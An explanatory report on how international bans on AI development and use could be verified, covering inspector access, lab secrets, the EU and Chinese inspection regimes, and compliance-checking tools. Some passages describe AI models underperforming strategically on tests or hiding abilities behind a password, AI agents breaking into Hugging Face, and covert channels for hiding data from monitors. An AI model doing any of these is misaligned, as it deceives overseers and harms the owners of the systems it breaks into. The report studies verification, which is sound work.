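A developer could also hide an ability deliberately, for example by training a model to perform poorly unless the user enters a password. Testers often look for hidden abilities by giving a model some further training on relevant examples, but this may fail if the model shows no trace of the ability for the training to strengthen. Harack and colleagues do not know whether skilled inspectors with full information would detect this. The inspectors might need to train other models with the same algorithm and see whether the declared model was suspiciously weak by comparison. Harack and colleagues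 also cite research showing that language models can underperform strategically, so a model that recognised a test might do this without its developer intending it.

A ban could instead cover ingredients that inspectors can check, such as training data about weapons. But a capable model may be able to work out something dangerous from published biology and chemistry. Several models that each pass a test could also form a more capable system together, and automated tests of the separate models might not reveal this.

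According to MIRI, AI models' abilities were still growing faster in 2026 than evaluators' capacity to test them. MIRI suggests that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development. For now, it is not technically feasible to verify a promise that a model has no dangerous abilities. Harack and colleagues suggest capping the size of models somewhat below the smallest that could plausibly pose a serious threat. A cap is easier to check, but it would also forbid many harmless models.

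### Automated AI research

Campaigners for AI red lines want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human authorisation. To check compliance, inspectors would have to observe how a laboratory does its research, including which experiments AI systems design, how long the systems work unattended and who approves the next training run.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, contains the most detailed proposal, called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would start with the jobs using the most compute and check whether these served capabilities research. They could also limit how long AI agents work alone, track how much compute a company uses to run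 its own models internally, and stop AI systems from starting training runs or approving releases. According to the commentary, companies already collect much of this evidence, and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

The devices in the Oxford and RAND studies would be less useful here because they are designed to identify which models, data and code somebody used, while this ban depends on who made the decisions. A chip may do the same work whether a person or an AI system ordered the experiment. Company logs could show the difference, but if a researcher approved every suggestion from an AI system, the logs would record human authorisation even though the system directed the research. Inspectors could see all of this and still disagree about whether a person was in charge.

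Small experiments are another gap. Baker and colleagues study only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and a useful idea for a better algorithm may need much less computing. Harack and colleagues add that a state can hardly prove that it has no secret research team.

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. The call for new tools suggests that the employees are less confident than the commentary's view that human inspectors would be enough.

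### Forbidden uses

Harack and colleagues think that rules on using AI are generally harder to verify than rules on developing it. People use models in many places and for many purposes, and checking that use exposes more private information. Most techniques for proving that a model produced a given answer are very slow. A small amount of use may also be enough to cause serious harm.

A data-centre operator could record requests and answers, commit to the record so that nobody could alter it later, and let inspectors choose a random sample. If inspectors checked 1 percent of the requests and recognised every forbidden one they saw, they would have an over 99 percent chance of finding at least one of 500 forbidden requests (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If there were only five, the chance would be about 5 percent. Sampling could therefore expose a mass-surveillance programme that sends many requests, but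 it would probably miss a few questions about making a pathogen.

Inspectors would also need evidence about the user, such as a contract or a police force's records. An AI system may find the same security flaw for a tester hired by the software's owner and for a criminal. The request and answer could be identical, so full access to the data centre would not show which use was forbidden.

If the weights leave the data centre, people can run copies on computers that nobody monitors. Harack and colleagues therefore consider strict control of weights, chips or both necessary for verifying rules on use. Baker and colleagues mostly leave small-scale use out of their study. They think on-chip security features and devices that tap data between chips might eventually cover it, but that power sensors and staff reports probably would not.

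### Autonomous weapons

Researchers have worked on verifying limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, longer than on any other area of AI verification. Harack and colleagues are least hopeful about this area.

An army might try to show that the AI in a drone has no control over the trigger. Inspectors would have to examine the drone's hardware and somehow check every other drone of that type. Even then, an automated system elsewhere could send the firing signal, as long as the drone stayed in contact with it. An army could also show that the drone's computer is too weak for full autonomy. Both checks appear technically possible, but they would reveal details of the weapon's design, almost any of which could help an enemy defeat it.

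If the rule concerns how the software behaves, inspectors have to approve a model and confirm that the army has installed it, but the army could replace it with an update the next day. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would identify the installed model without exposing it, but they know of nobody who has built it and think it might take several years of focused work.

Alternatively, each weapon could log what it did, and the army could reveal the records later, perhaps years after the fighting. This requires no speculative technology. Somebody would still have to decide from the records and the circumstances whether an attack was lawful, and human assessors would learn a good deal about the army's operations. In international discussions such as the Geneva talks, states have moved towards softer measures, and each mostly checks its own compliance.

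### The prohibitions compared

The last column of the table is an inference from these sources, not a rating that any of them gives.

| Prohibition | What inspectors would have to observe | Access needed | Unknown even with full access to declared sites | Could inspectors replace missing technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a cap | Number of chips, the work they did, links between jobs | Site visits, logs, repeated samples of the work | Undeclared chips; whether the cap still excludes dangerous models | Largely, at declared sites |
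| Dangerous capabilities | What the model can do, and whether it is the declared model | Weights, training data, code | Abilities that tests did not reveal | No |
| Automated AI research | Who designs experiments and approves training runs | Internal messages, work logs, staff, records of chip use | Whether human approval is meaningful; small or secret projects | Partly |
| Forbidden uses | Requests, answers, users and their purposes | User records, data-centre logs, evidence from the user | Purpose in ambiguous cases; copies running elsewhere | For widespread use in data centres |
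| Autonomous weapons | Hardware, installed software, conduct in combat | Weapon designs, individual weapons, combat records | Software installed after the inspection | Only for the weapons and moment inspected |

### Inspectors instead of instruments

Scher and Thiergart say that access can often replace technology. The AI Frontiers commentary makes the stronger claim that states could slow AI development "without needing a single new invention". If these claims are right, the objection to many AI bans is political rather than technical, since a government that calls such a ban unverifiable would be refusing to admit inspectors.

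This is plausible for training runs because much of the missing technology would protect the host's secrets. A neutral data centre, for example, would let inspectors check sensitive records without reading them. Inspectors who were allowed to read the records would not need one. Harack and colleagues' "no" for data-centre rules assumes a secretive host, so it might not apply to a civilian company whose government had agreed to open it to inspection.

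The substitution does not work for dangerous capabilities, because more access does not create a test that reliably finds every ability. Access to declared sites also does not reveal chips at undeclared ones. To find those chips, the AI Frontiers article proposes using chip makers' records, satellite images and data on electricity use.

Whole-lab inspection has practical weaknesses too. One suggestion is that AI agents, including the company's own, could help inspectors search the records, but inspectors who used the company's agents would depend on a tool the company controls. Read-only access also shows only what the logging system records, and a government that had ordered a company to cheat could keep a job out of the logs. Inspectors would need independent evidence, such as power measurements, to notice the missing job.

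The proposal also focuses on companies. A government could move forbidden work to a military laboratory, where it would have stronger reasons to refuse inspectors. If the chips there fell outside the agreement, uncertainty about undeclared computing would grow, however open the companies were.

American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, according to an AI Frontiers article. Inspectors can also count chips. But people can copy model weights, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a set of data.

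### How far to trust the estimates

Many of the people making these judgements want agreements to succeed. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and the AI Frontiers writers argue for a slowdown. Harack and colleagues say they are not advocating any agreement, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. Still, such studies are likely to come from people who hope verification will work, because people who oppose limits on AI have little reason to spend months designing ways to verify them.

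The AI Frontiers article summarises sceptics' objections to such plans. Sceptics say that countries would refuse checks that leaked trade secrets, and that the tools that avoid leaks are not yet robust. A state could fake the work its chips appear to do, extract the secret keys that identify them, or even use lasers to alter data inside them. Sceptics conclude that a slowdown would have to wait for years of research. The article does not claim that current devices could withstand such attacks, but argues that human inspectors make the devices unnecessary at first. That argument is of little use if the host country will accept only devices.

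Harack and colleagues object that some earlier researchers, including Vaynman and Volpe, declared AI verification politically infeasible without examining privacy-preserving technology. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that the obstacles are permanent, but it does not help a negotiator in 2026 who needs a finished system. The RAND and MIRI researchers admit that most of the technical methods are not ready.

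The timetables are the least certain figures. Harack and colleagues estimate one to three years for data centres, but in their appendix on security they advise readers to assume that any system has weaknesses unless experts have examined it extremely closely for years or even decades. They add that no hardware safeguard is sure to withstand a great power with unrestricted physical access to it. Continuous monitoring of the hardware could reduce this danger, but the monitoring equipment would need the same scrutiny. States might therefore have a working system within three years and still need much longer to trust it against a rival's best engineers.

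## What inspectors would see: weights, trade secrets, training data and defence work

Human inspectors can do much of the missing technology's job at declared sites, but only by seeing things that the devices would have hidden. Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" to mean protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft. A government would also want to protect its military secrets. These kinds of secrets leak in different ways and differ in value to a rival, so a host might let inspectors see some but not others.

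### Model weights

Inspectors can test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it questions over the internet, as a customer would, without access to the weights. But then they cannot be sure which model is answering, and they may miss an ability that the developer has hidden. To confirm the model's identity and search for hidden abilities, they would have to work on the developer's own machines. Taking away a copy of the weights would be easiest for the inspectors and worst for the developer.

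A thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole model and save nearly all the cost of training one. The thief could also train away the safeguards, and the developer could not get the weights back. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, makes this last point about developers who publish their weights, saying they have little power to control or withdraw them once people have downloaded copies.

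Monitoring devices could leak weights too. A tap on the traffic between chips would pick up pieces of the model and of the code the chips are running, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the tap. Checks that rely on power sensors would probably also require inspectors to repeat some of the work on a separate, trusted cluster, which would need a copy of the model. Security features built into the chips would give the clearest view, but the host would have to trust the chipmaker.

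How much this concern matters depends on the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower development of the most powerful models in September 2026. According to Zhao, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for measures against weight theft and a block on chip sales to China. It is hard to imagine him letting Chinese inspectors near Anthropic's weights. Developers that publish their weights, as several Chinese companies do, have no need to protect them from inspectors.

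### Trade secrets

Maienza writes in *Trade secrets in the AI era*, a note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, that an AI developer's advantage often lies less in its source code than in how it trains the system. Developers therefore rely increasingly on trade secrets, sometimes instead of patents. Most checks on training would expose these secrets. Inspectors who repeat parts of a training run need the code and settings, and inspectors who read a laboratory's messages would also see its failed experiments and plans.

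Inspectors would remember much of this, and searching them as they left would not prevent it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, Anthropic and OpenAI fear that outside evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. In October 2026, the safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two laboratories at once. Both companies may soon sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, so a leak could be expensive.

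In one respect a training method is worth more than a set of weights, because a competitor can use it in every later model, while stolen weights go out of date. The design of a cluster would help a competitor that has enough chips but can't make them work together well. A development schedule loses its value sooner, though a rival government might want to know when the next model is due.

Reuters also reports that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property. This would be a particular problem under a cap on training runs, because inspectors would have to measure compute. Anthropic treats information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Inspectors could report only whether a run had stayed under the cap, but a person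 or device would first need access to the figure.

### Training data

Inspectors would need the training data to check that it contains no banned dangerous material, or to repeat part of a training run. The data may contain private messages, medical details, pirated books and, if the model was built for a government, state secrets.

A competitor could learn from inspectors' training data records which sources a developer used and in what proportions. Authors and publishers could use the same records as evidence in a copyright case, so a developer may fear the records even if no rival ever sees them. The European Commission has already met reluctance to disclose training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 AI companies had neither published the detailed summaries of training content that EU law requires nor joined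 informal talks about complying. Their reasons may have ranged from copyright worries to neglect.

Personal data raises a security concern as well as a privacy one, because a foreign intelligence service could search it for officials and their contacts. Chinese regulators already worry about a similar leak through merchants who sell access to Claude on Chinese shopping sites and relay customers' requests through servers abroad. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV mentions official scrutiny of data leakage and of prominent users. Anthropic withholds customer data even from the evaluators it trusts most.

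Inspectors would seldom need to read the training data themselves. Software could search it for forbidden material and report only what it found. However, the developer would have to trust the software, and the inspectors would have to trust that the developer had supplied all the data.

### Defence work

Suppose an intelligence agency rents a tenth of a data centre to translate intercepted calls, and inspectors come to check a cap on training runs. Unless the owner reveals what the agency is doing, the inspectors cannot account for how those chips are used. Work unrelated to AI, such as simulating a weapon, causes the same difficulty, and Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to non-AI work in AI data centres.

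Sealing the job would hide its content but not its size. Power readings might show a burst of activity just before a military operation, and yearly totals could reveal the limits of national capacity that Daley warns about. Unlike a company, which can sue over a lost trade secret, an army may discover that it has exposed a weakness only in a war.

Researchers such as Harack et al. and Vaynman and Volpe mostly predict this objection rather than document it. The Reagan administration's stance on spacecraft makes the prediction reasonable, but it does not show how strongly a defence ministry would object to a check designed to address its concerns.

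### What the European Commission may demand

Some companies already face, or have accepted, access that looks nearly as intrusive as anything in the treaty proposals. The European Commission has the widest legal powers. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, to investigate serious risks or when the provider's documents do not settle whether it is complying. The office can appoint independent experts and ask for access, including to source code.

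The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that "access" can include model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

Several rules protect the company. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and choose a level of access that suits that purpose. Before appointing an expert, it considers any contracts the expert has had with the company over at least the previous 12 months and examines the expert's security arrangements. Experts must keep what they learn confidential. *Article 78*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code.

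Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that this duty would favour companies, since they can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality, while regulators must show that disclosure is strictly necessary. The 2026 rules weaken that objection. Providers must now remove technical and other constraints that would materially impede an evaluation, and the Commission can fine those that obstruct one up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But nobody yet knows how a court would treat a company that refused to open its weights.

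The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. It asked some developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and the 30-odd others about copyright and their training data. These requests were a step below the evaluations in which the Commission could demand weights, and by September its most intrusive powers were still largely untried. It was by then building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

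These powers also do not cover defence work, because the AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What Chinese regulators may inspect

China's binding rules are in its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which Zhao says cover companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, and some services must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Officials must keep confidential any state and trade secrets they learn. Zhao cites no particular inspection, so his account is better evidence of what the law requires companies to accept than of how thoroughly officials inspect them.

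The rules apply to services, so inspections begin when a company launches a product. Independent outsiders have no right to stay in the laboratory during development. A separate safety framework calls for safety testing during training and mentions models that deceive evaluators or improve themselves, but it is only guidance. The binding rules might not apply at all to a company that published a model's weights without running a service.

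Chinese companies are therefore already used to the idea that the state may examine their training data, which a treaty inspector might also want to see. But their own government has no commercial reason to pass their methods to a foreign competitor, and it could restrict what they showed to anyone else.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

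On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and certain details of model architecture. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, see less and need permission to publish, according to Infobae.

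OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data, but only as far as each project requires. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with a right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that this arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak only to some of the staff, and no project checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the same.

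Their dismissal shows how sensitive these contacts can be. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and a spokesperson said they had broken rules on handling sensitive company information.

An earlier investigation gives a better idea of what such access yields. During the summer, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine the incident. The investigators planned a two-day visit but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report.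 They stood by their findings and praised the access, but told readers that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced some of their drafting decisions, Reuters reports.

Inspectors of a whole lab would face the same problem with incomplete records. OpenAI had invited its investigators, whereas a government hiding a forbidden training run would presumably leave gaps in the records that are harder to notice.

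Much of the argument between companies and evaluators, however, was about publication. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over whole reports. A treaty inspector could see the same records and publish only a verdict on compliance. A company that resists public reports because it is worried about embarrassment or its share price might therefore accept a confidential inspection. Confidentiality would not help if the company feared what the inspectors themselves would learn.

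In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators become part of American law. Under the current arrangements, the company grants the access and can presumably end it, and the proposal would remove that weakness.

### Copying by distillation

Distillation means using one model's answers to train another. Developers do it legitimately with their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of distilling American models without permission, which US officials describe as theft on an "industrial scale". In September 2026, according to Bloomberg, Anthropic claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had routed nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passed off the results as its own. Beijing called the recent American claims groundless, accused Washington of a double standard,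 and threatened to retaliate if the US took further action against Chinese companies.

American companies are trying to stop rivals from learning from their models' answers, which any paying customer can obtain. They would presumably fight much harder to protect the weights, which produce every answer a model can give. Amodei wants policymakers to prevent unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries, and wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

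The dispute can also support the opposite argument, that if a rival can already learn a good deal about a model by buying access to it, the extra loss from an inspection is smaller than the model's whole value. This argument is strongest for inspectors who only ask the model questions, because they would see little more than a customer does. It is weak for inspections of weights and training methods, because distillation may pass on many of a model's abilities without revealing either. The allegation against Moonshot also does not establish how much that company learned.

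Governments have so far treated protecting these secrets as one interest among several. The secrets are valuable enough to cause a diplomatic dispute, but the Trump administration has held back from sanctions over distillation, partly because China can restrict exports of rare earths, the metals in many high-tech weapons.

### Why a rival is a different visitor

Anthropic can let METR in because it chose METR, a court would enforce their contract, and METR does not sell models, so most of what it learns would be of little use to it. None of this would apply to an inspector from a rival state. He might work for an intelligence service, and his government would be unlikely to punish him for bringing home a training method.

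More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked that AI companies neither own the evaluators nor have other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. They were worried about reviewers who are too close to the company, whereas under a treaty between rivals, each side would worry that the other's inspectors were loyal to a competitor.

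The European Commission's powers come closer to foreign inspection, since it can demand model weights from American companies. But the EU is an American ally, and companies comply with its law in return for access to its market. The US government has not agreed to let European officials into American laboratories, including its own. China has no comparable incentive to offer a company that does not sell there.

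Limiting what inspectors can see would not resolve all of China's concerns. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of any safety proposal that also seeks to preserve an American lead. Amodei's proposal does, though Amodei also calls for coordination with authoritarian governments. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told Bloomberg that dialogue on sensitive technical issues first requires "mutual political trust", and that China would like Washington to lift its export controls.

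The domestic arrangements show that a laboratory can admit outsiders, give them computers and desks, withhold a few categories of information and carry on working. This answers the claim that AI laboratories are too delicate to inspect at all, but it leaves open whether they would admit a rival's inspectors.

### Separate data centres for civilian and military work

Inspections would be easier to accept if classified work were kept out of the data centres that inspectors visit. Armies would run it on their own chips at sealed sites, and everything else would be open to checks. This would reduce what Vaynman and Volpe call the integration of the technology, since inspectors at civilian sites would no longer come across military work. Under managed access, which negotiators wrote into the chemical weapons treaty, secrets instead stay at the inspected site but are hidden from inspectors.

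The sealed sites then become the obvious place to cheat. In an invented example, a country has 100,000 AI chips and sets aside 8,000 for its army, and a forbidden training run takes 1 million chip-days. The army's chips could finish the run in 125 days without outsiders knowing. With 800 chips the run would take more than three years, and the model might be out of date by then. The exemption is therefore safe only if it is small, but armies that expect to rely on AI are unlikely to want a small one.

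Inspectors could make a larger exemption safer by checking only the cables at the sealed site. The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart suggest would make a large training run difficult, but the army could still use finished models. This would suit an army that buys its models from companies, though one that wants to train its own would object. Inspectors would also need to return regularly to check that nobody had changed the cables.

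If military computing were confined to separate, sealed sites, military users could no longer rent commercial computing when they needed more, and a rival would know which buildings to watch or bomb. Inspectors would also have to make sure that chips did not move from civilian sites to sealed ones, by counting them at both kinds of site or at least at the gates.

Separation would not help with every prohibition either. A company could train a permitted model at an open site and deliver it to the army, which could then use it at a closed site for mass surveillance or to select targets. Separation makes limits on training easier to verify, but verifying a ban on military uses of AI would still require inspectors to enter the sites that separation closes to them.

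## Tests of tools that prove compliance without revealing secrets

Nuclear scientists have built sealed machines that check a country's secret data without revealing it to inspectors. One of them, CIVET, used simple hardware and jointly written software to analyse radiation readings from a warhead, and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail. Engineers are now trying to do the same for data centres, and since 2025 some have published measurements.

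### From a record to a verdict

Most of the proposals start with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short code. The same data always give the same code, but in practice nobody can recover the data from the code or find other data that produce it. The code can therefore serve as a cryptographic commitment.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, follows one request to a chatbot through the whole process:

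1. The request reaches the data centre through a cable with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic. The answer leaves through the same cable.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash and sends only the hashes to the verifier, the state that is checking. A splitter in the glass fibre gives the host the same signal, so the host can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
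3. The host stores the full traffic and notes which jobs it came from.
4. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The host feeds the matching data into a sealed group of computers. If the data are missing or give a different hash, the host has failed the check.
6. The sealed computers repeat the original calculation with the declared model and compare the answers. They then run the tests that both states agreed on, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
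7. A verdict comes out. If nothing is wrong, it need only repeat the hashes that the verifier picked. Otherwise it points to the suspicious ones.

Researchers differ on where to put the sealed computers. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides verify together. Cankaya would put the computers inside each host's own facility, so that confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form. A host might prefer this, but computers controlled by the verifier would then process the host's secrets in every monitored data centre, and the computers at each site would need extremely careful guarding. A single neutral site is easier to guard, but the data have to travel there. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures this information could be among a government's most sensitive, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

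### How many records to check

The verifier can afford to repeat only a sample of the work. Suppose the host divides its declared work into segments, of which k are false, and the sealed computers repeat a random fraction f of all segments. Each false segment escapes with probability 1 − f. The chance that at least one turns up in the sample is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. With only 30 false segments, it falls to 26 percent.

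The verifier can also calculate the chance of detection from the number of checks. If a proportion p of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of detecting a false segment if 1 percent are false, and that 3,000 checks give the same chance if 0.1 percent are false. These figures do not depend on the size of the data centre.

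In a hypothetical example, a data centre logs 10 million segments a day. If 100,000 of them were false, a verifier would very probably detect the problem with 300 checks. If only 300 were false, the verifier would need 100,000 checks, or 1 percent of the total, for the same chance of detection. Sampling therefore needs few checks to detect a violation that takes up a noticeable share of the machines, such as a large training run.

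Above all, these formulas assume that the host declared every segment. Even a 100 percent sample would miss work that never entered the records. The host must also have committed to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, which is the purpose of the hashes.

The recomputation also has to detect every false segment in the sample. If it detected only half of them, the chance of catching at least one of 300 false segments with a 1 percent sample would drop from 95 to 78 percent.

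If one honest segment in 10,000 failed the check because of a glitch, 100,000 checks a day would produce about ten false alarms a day. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs, and wants states to measure typical false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate them. On the forum LessWrong, where the draft also appeared as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a commenter objected that a cheat could exploit frequent false alarms by persuading the verifier to ignore them all.

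### Repeating a model's answers

Step 6, the recomputation, is hard because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order changes with the type of chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times without deliberate randomness and produced 80 different answers.

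Their own method allows for this noise. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each partly at random, using random numbers that all follow from a starting value called a seed. If the checker uses the same seed as the provider, the output can vary very little, and more than 98 percent of the tokens in their tests matched exactly. Where a token differs, the checker measures how far it scored below the token the declared model would have chosen, and averages this gap over many tokens. Rounding produces small gaps, while a different model or setting produces larger ones.

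Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). For each model, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. In some set-ups, the provider ran the promised model on different chips or with different software. In others, the provider broke the promise in one way, for example by running a heavily compressed copy of the model.

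Detection was scored by AUC at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, where 1 means a perfect detector and 0.5 means guesswork. For the compressed copy, the score passed 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph. Subtler compression took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect reliably. With the largest model and a mixture of honest hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in randomness. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, it detected these changes too.

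The test adds no work for the provider, and the checker can read a finished text in one pass, often three to five times faster than a model writes it. A second version compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the heavily compressed copy, but the provider has to compute and send the fingerprints, which took about 7 bytes per token in the hardest case. Fingerprints also show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

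These are laboratory results, on at most four chips sharing one copy of a model. The work was mainly meant to let customers check whether a company was serving the model it advertised. The researchers tested one attempt at concealment, which left a simpler detector little better than guessing but did not defeat theirs. A government trying to evade a treaty would be much more persistent.

Small mismatches that a customer could ignore might matter under a treaty, because a host could hide information in them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that current tolerances would let a host hide about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips answering users at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

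Exact recomputation would remove most of this room. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model, using software that imitates the chip. The software is a proof of concept and has not been optimised for speed. The host would have to log details such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in 2026 that makes a large commercial model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of performance.

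There is less evidence on training. Scher and Thiergart describe partially re-running declared work as a proposal, and Baker and colleagues still list recognising code and data designed to pass such a check as an open problem. Showing that a data centre's chips were busy answering users may help verify a cap on training runs, since the chips could not have been training a model at the same time.

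Recomputation confirms that a record is true. The sealed computers must then determine whether the work was allowed, which is easy if the rule is a list of approved models but hard if it forbids a purpose. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, a program built on Claude read power, memory and other measurements and classified the work as training or inference. In another project, an AI auditor read private files and could answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Cankaya considers it an open question whether such auditors can withstand deliberate manipulation.

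### Proofs that need no sealed room

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host proves mathematically that a certain calculation gave a certain answer, and the verifier can check the proof without learning the private data behind it. The host would not need to show its data even to a sealed computer.

The difficulty is the time these proofs take. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation from this figure that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days of preparation, and conclude that such proofs are impractical for commercial use.

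Cankaya is more optimistic because a verifier needs only hundreds or thousands of proofs per audit. At 803 seconds each, 300 proofs would occupy one chip for just under three days, not counting preparation. This estimate assumes one proof per pass over a text, rather than one per token as in the extrapolation.

Besides being slow, the proofs work with whole numbers and do not exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips. Combining them with software that does is an unsolved problem. Most systems also require the host to publish the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers. Anthropic keeps some details of this kind even from METR. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture, but Cankaya describes it only for models that process images.

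### Finding work that nobody declared

Sampling cannot find undeclared work, so several groups are trying to leave no room for it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device on every line between a data centre and the outside world. It would commit to all traffic and remove places to hide data in the technical information that accompanies each message. It would not stop secret work inside the building, but it would make the results hard to get out. These lines would have to be the only way out, so guards and sensors would need to rule out other channels such as radio signals.

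The researchers have tested the idea only in a small software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical line at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They note that others have built devices that reach this speed on similar tasks, but those devices were designed on the assumption that one party would control them. A demonstration version should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

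Network taps are ordinary equipment, and the German stock exchange uses them to record trades. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01 percent to its cost. Taps on the much busier cables between chips would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably have to sample the traffic. These are desk estimates, and engineers still need to establish whether the optical signal between chips is strong enough to split.

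Monitoring training would require either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on those inner cables. Inference (answering users) is easier to monitor because a few hundred chips can work as a self-contained unit. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with a demonstration on inference alone.

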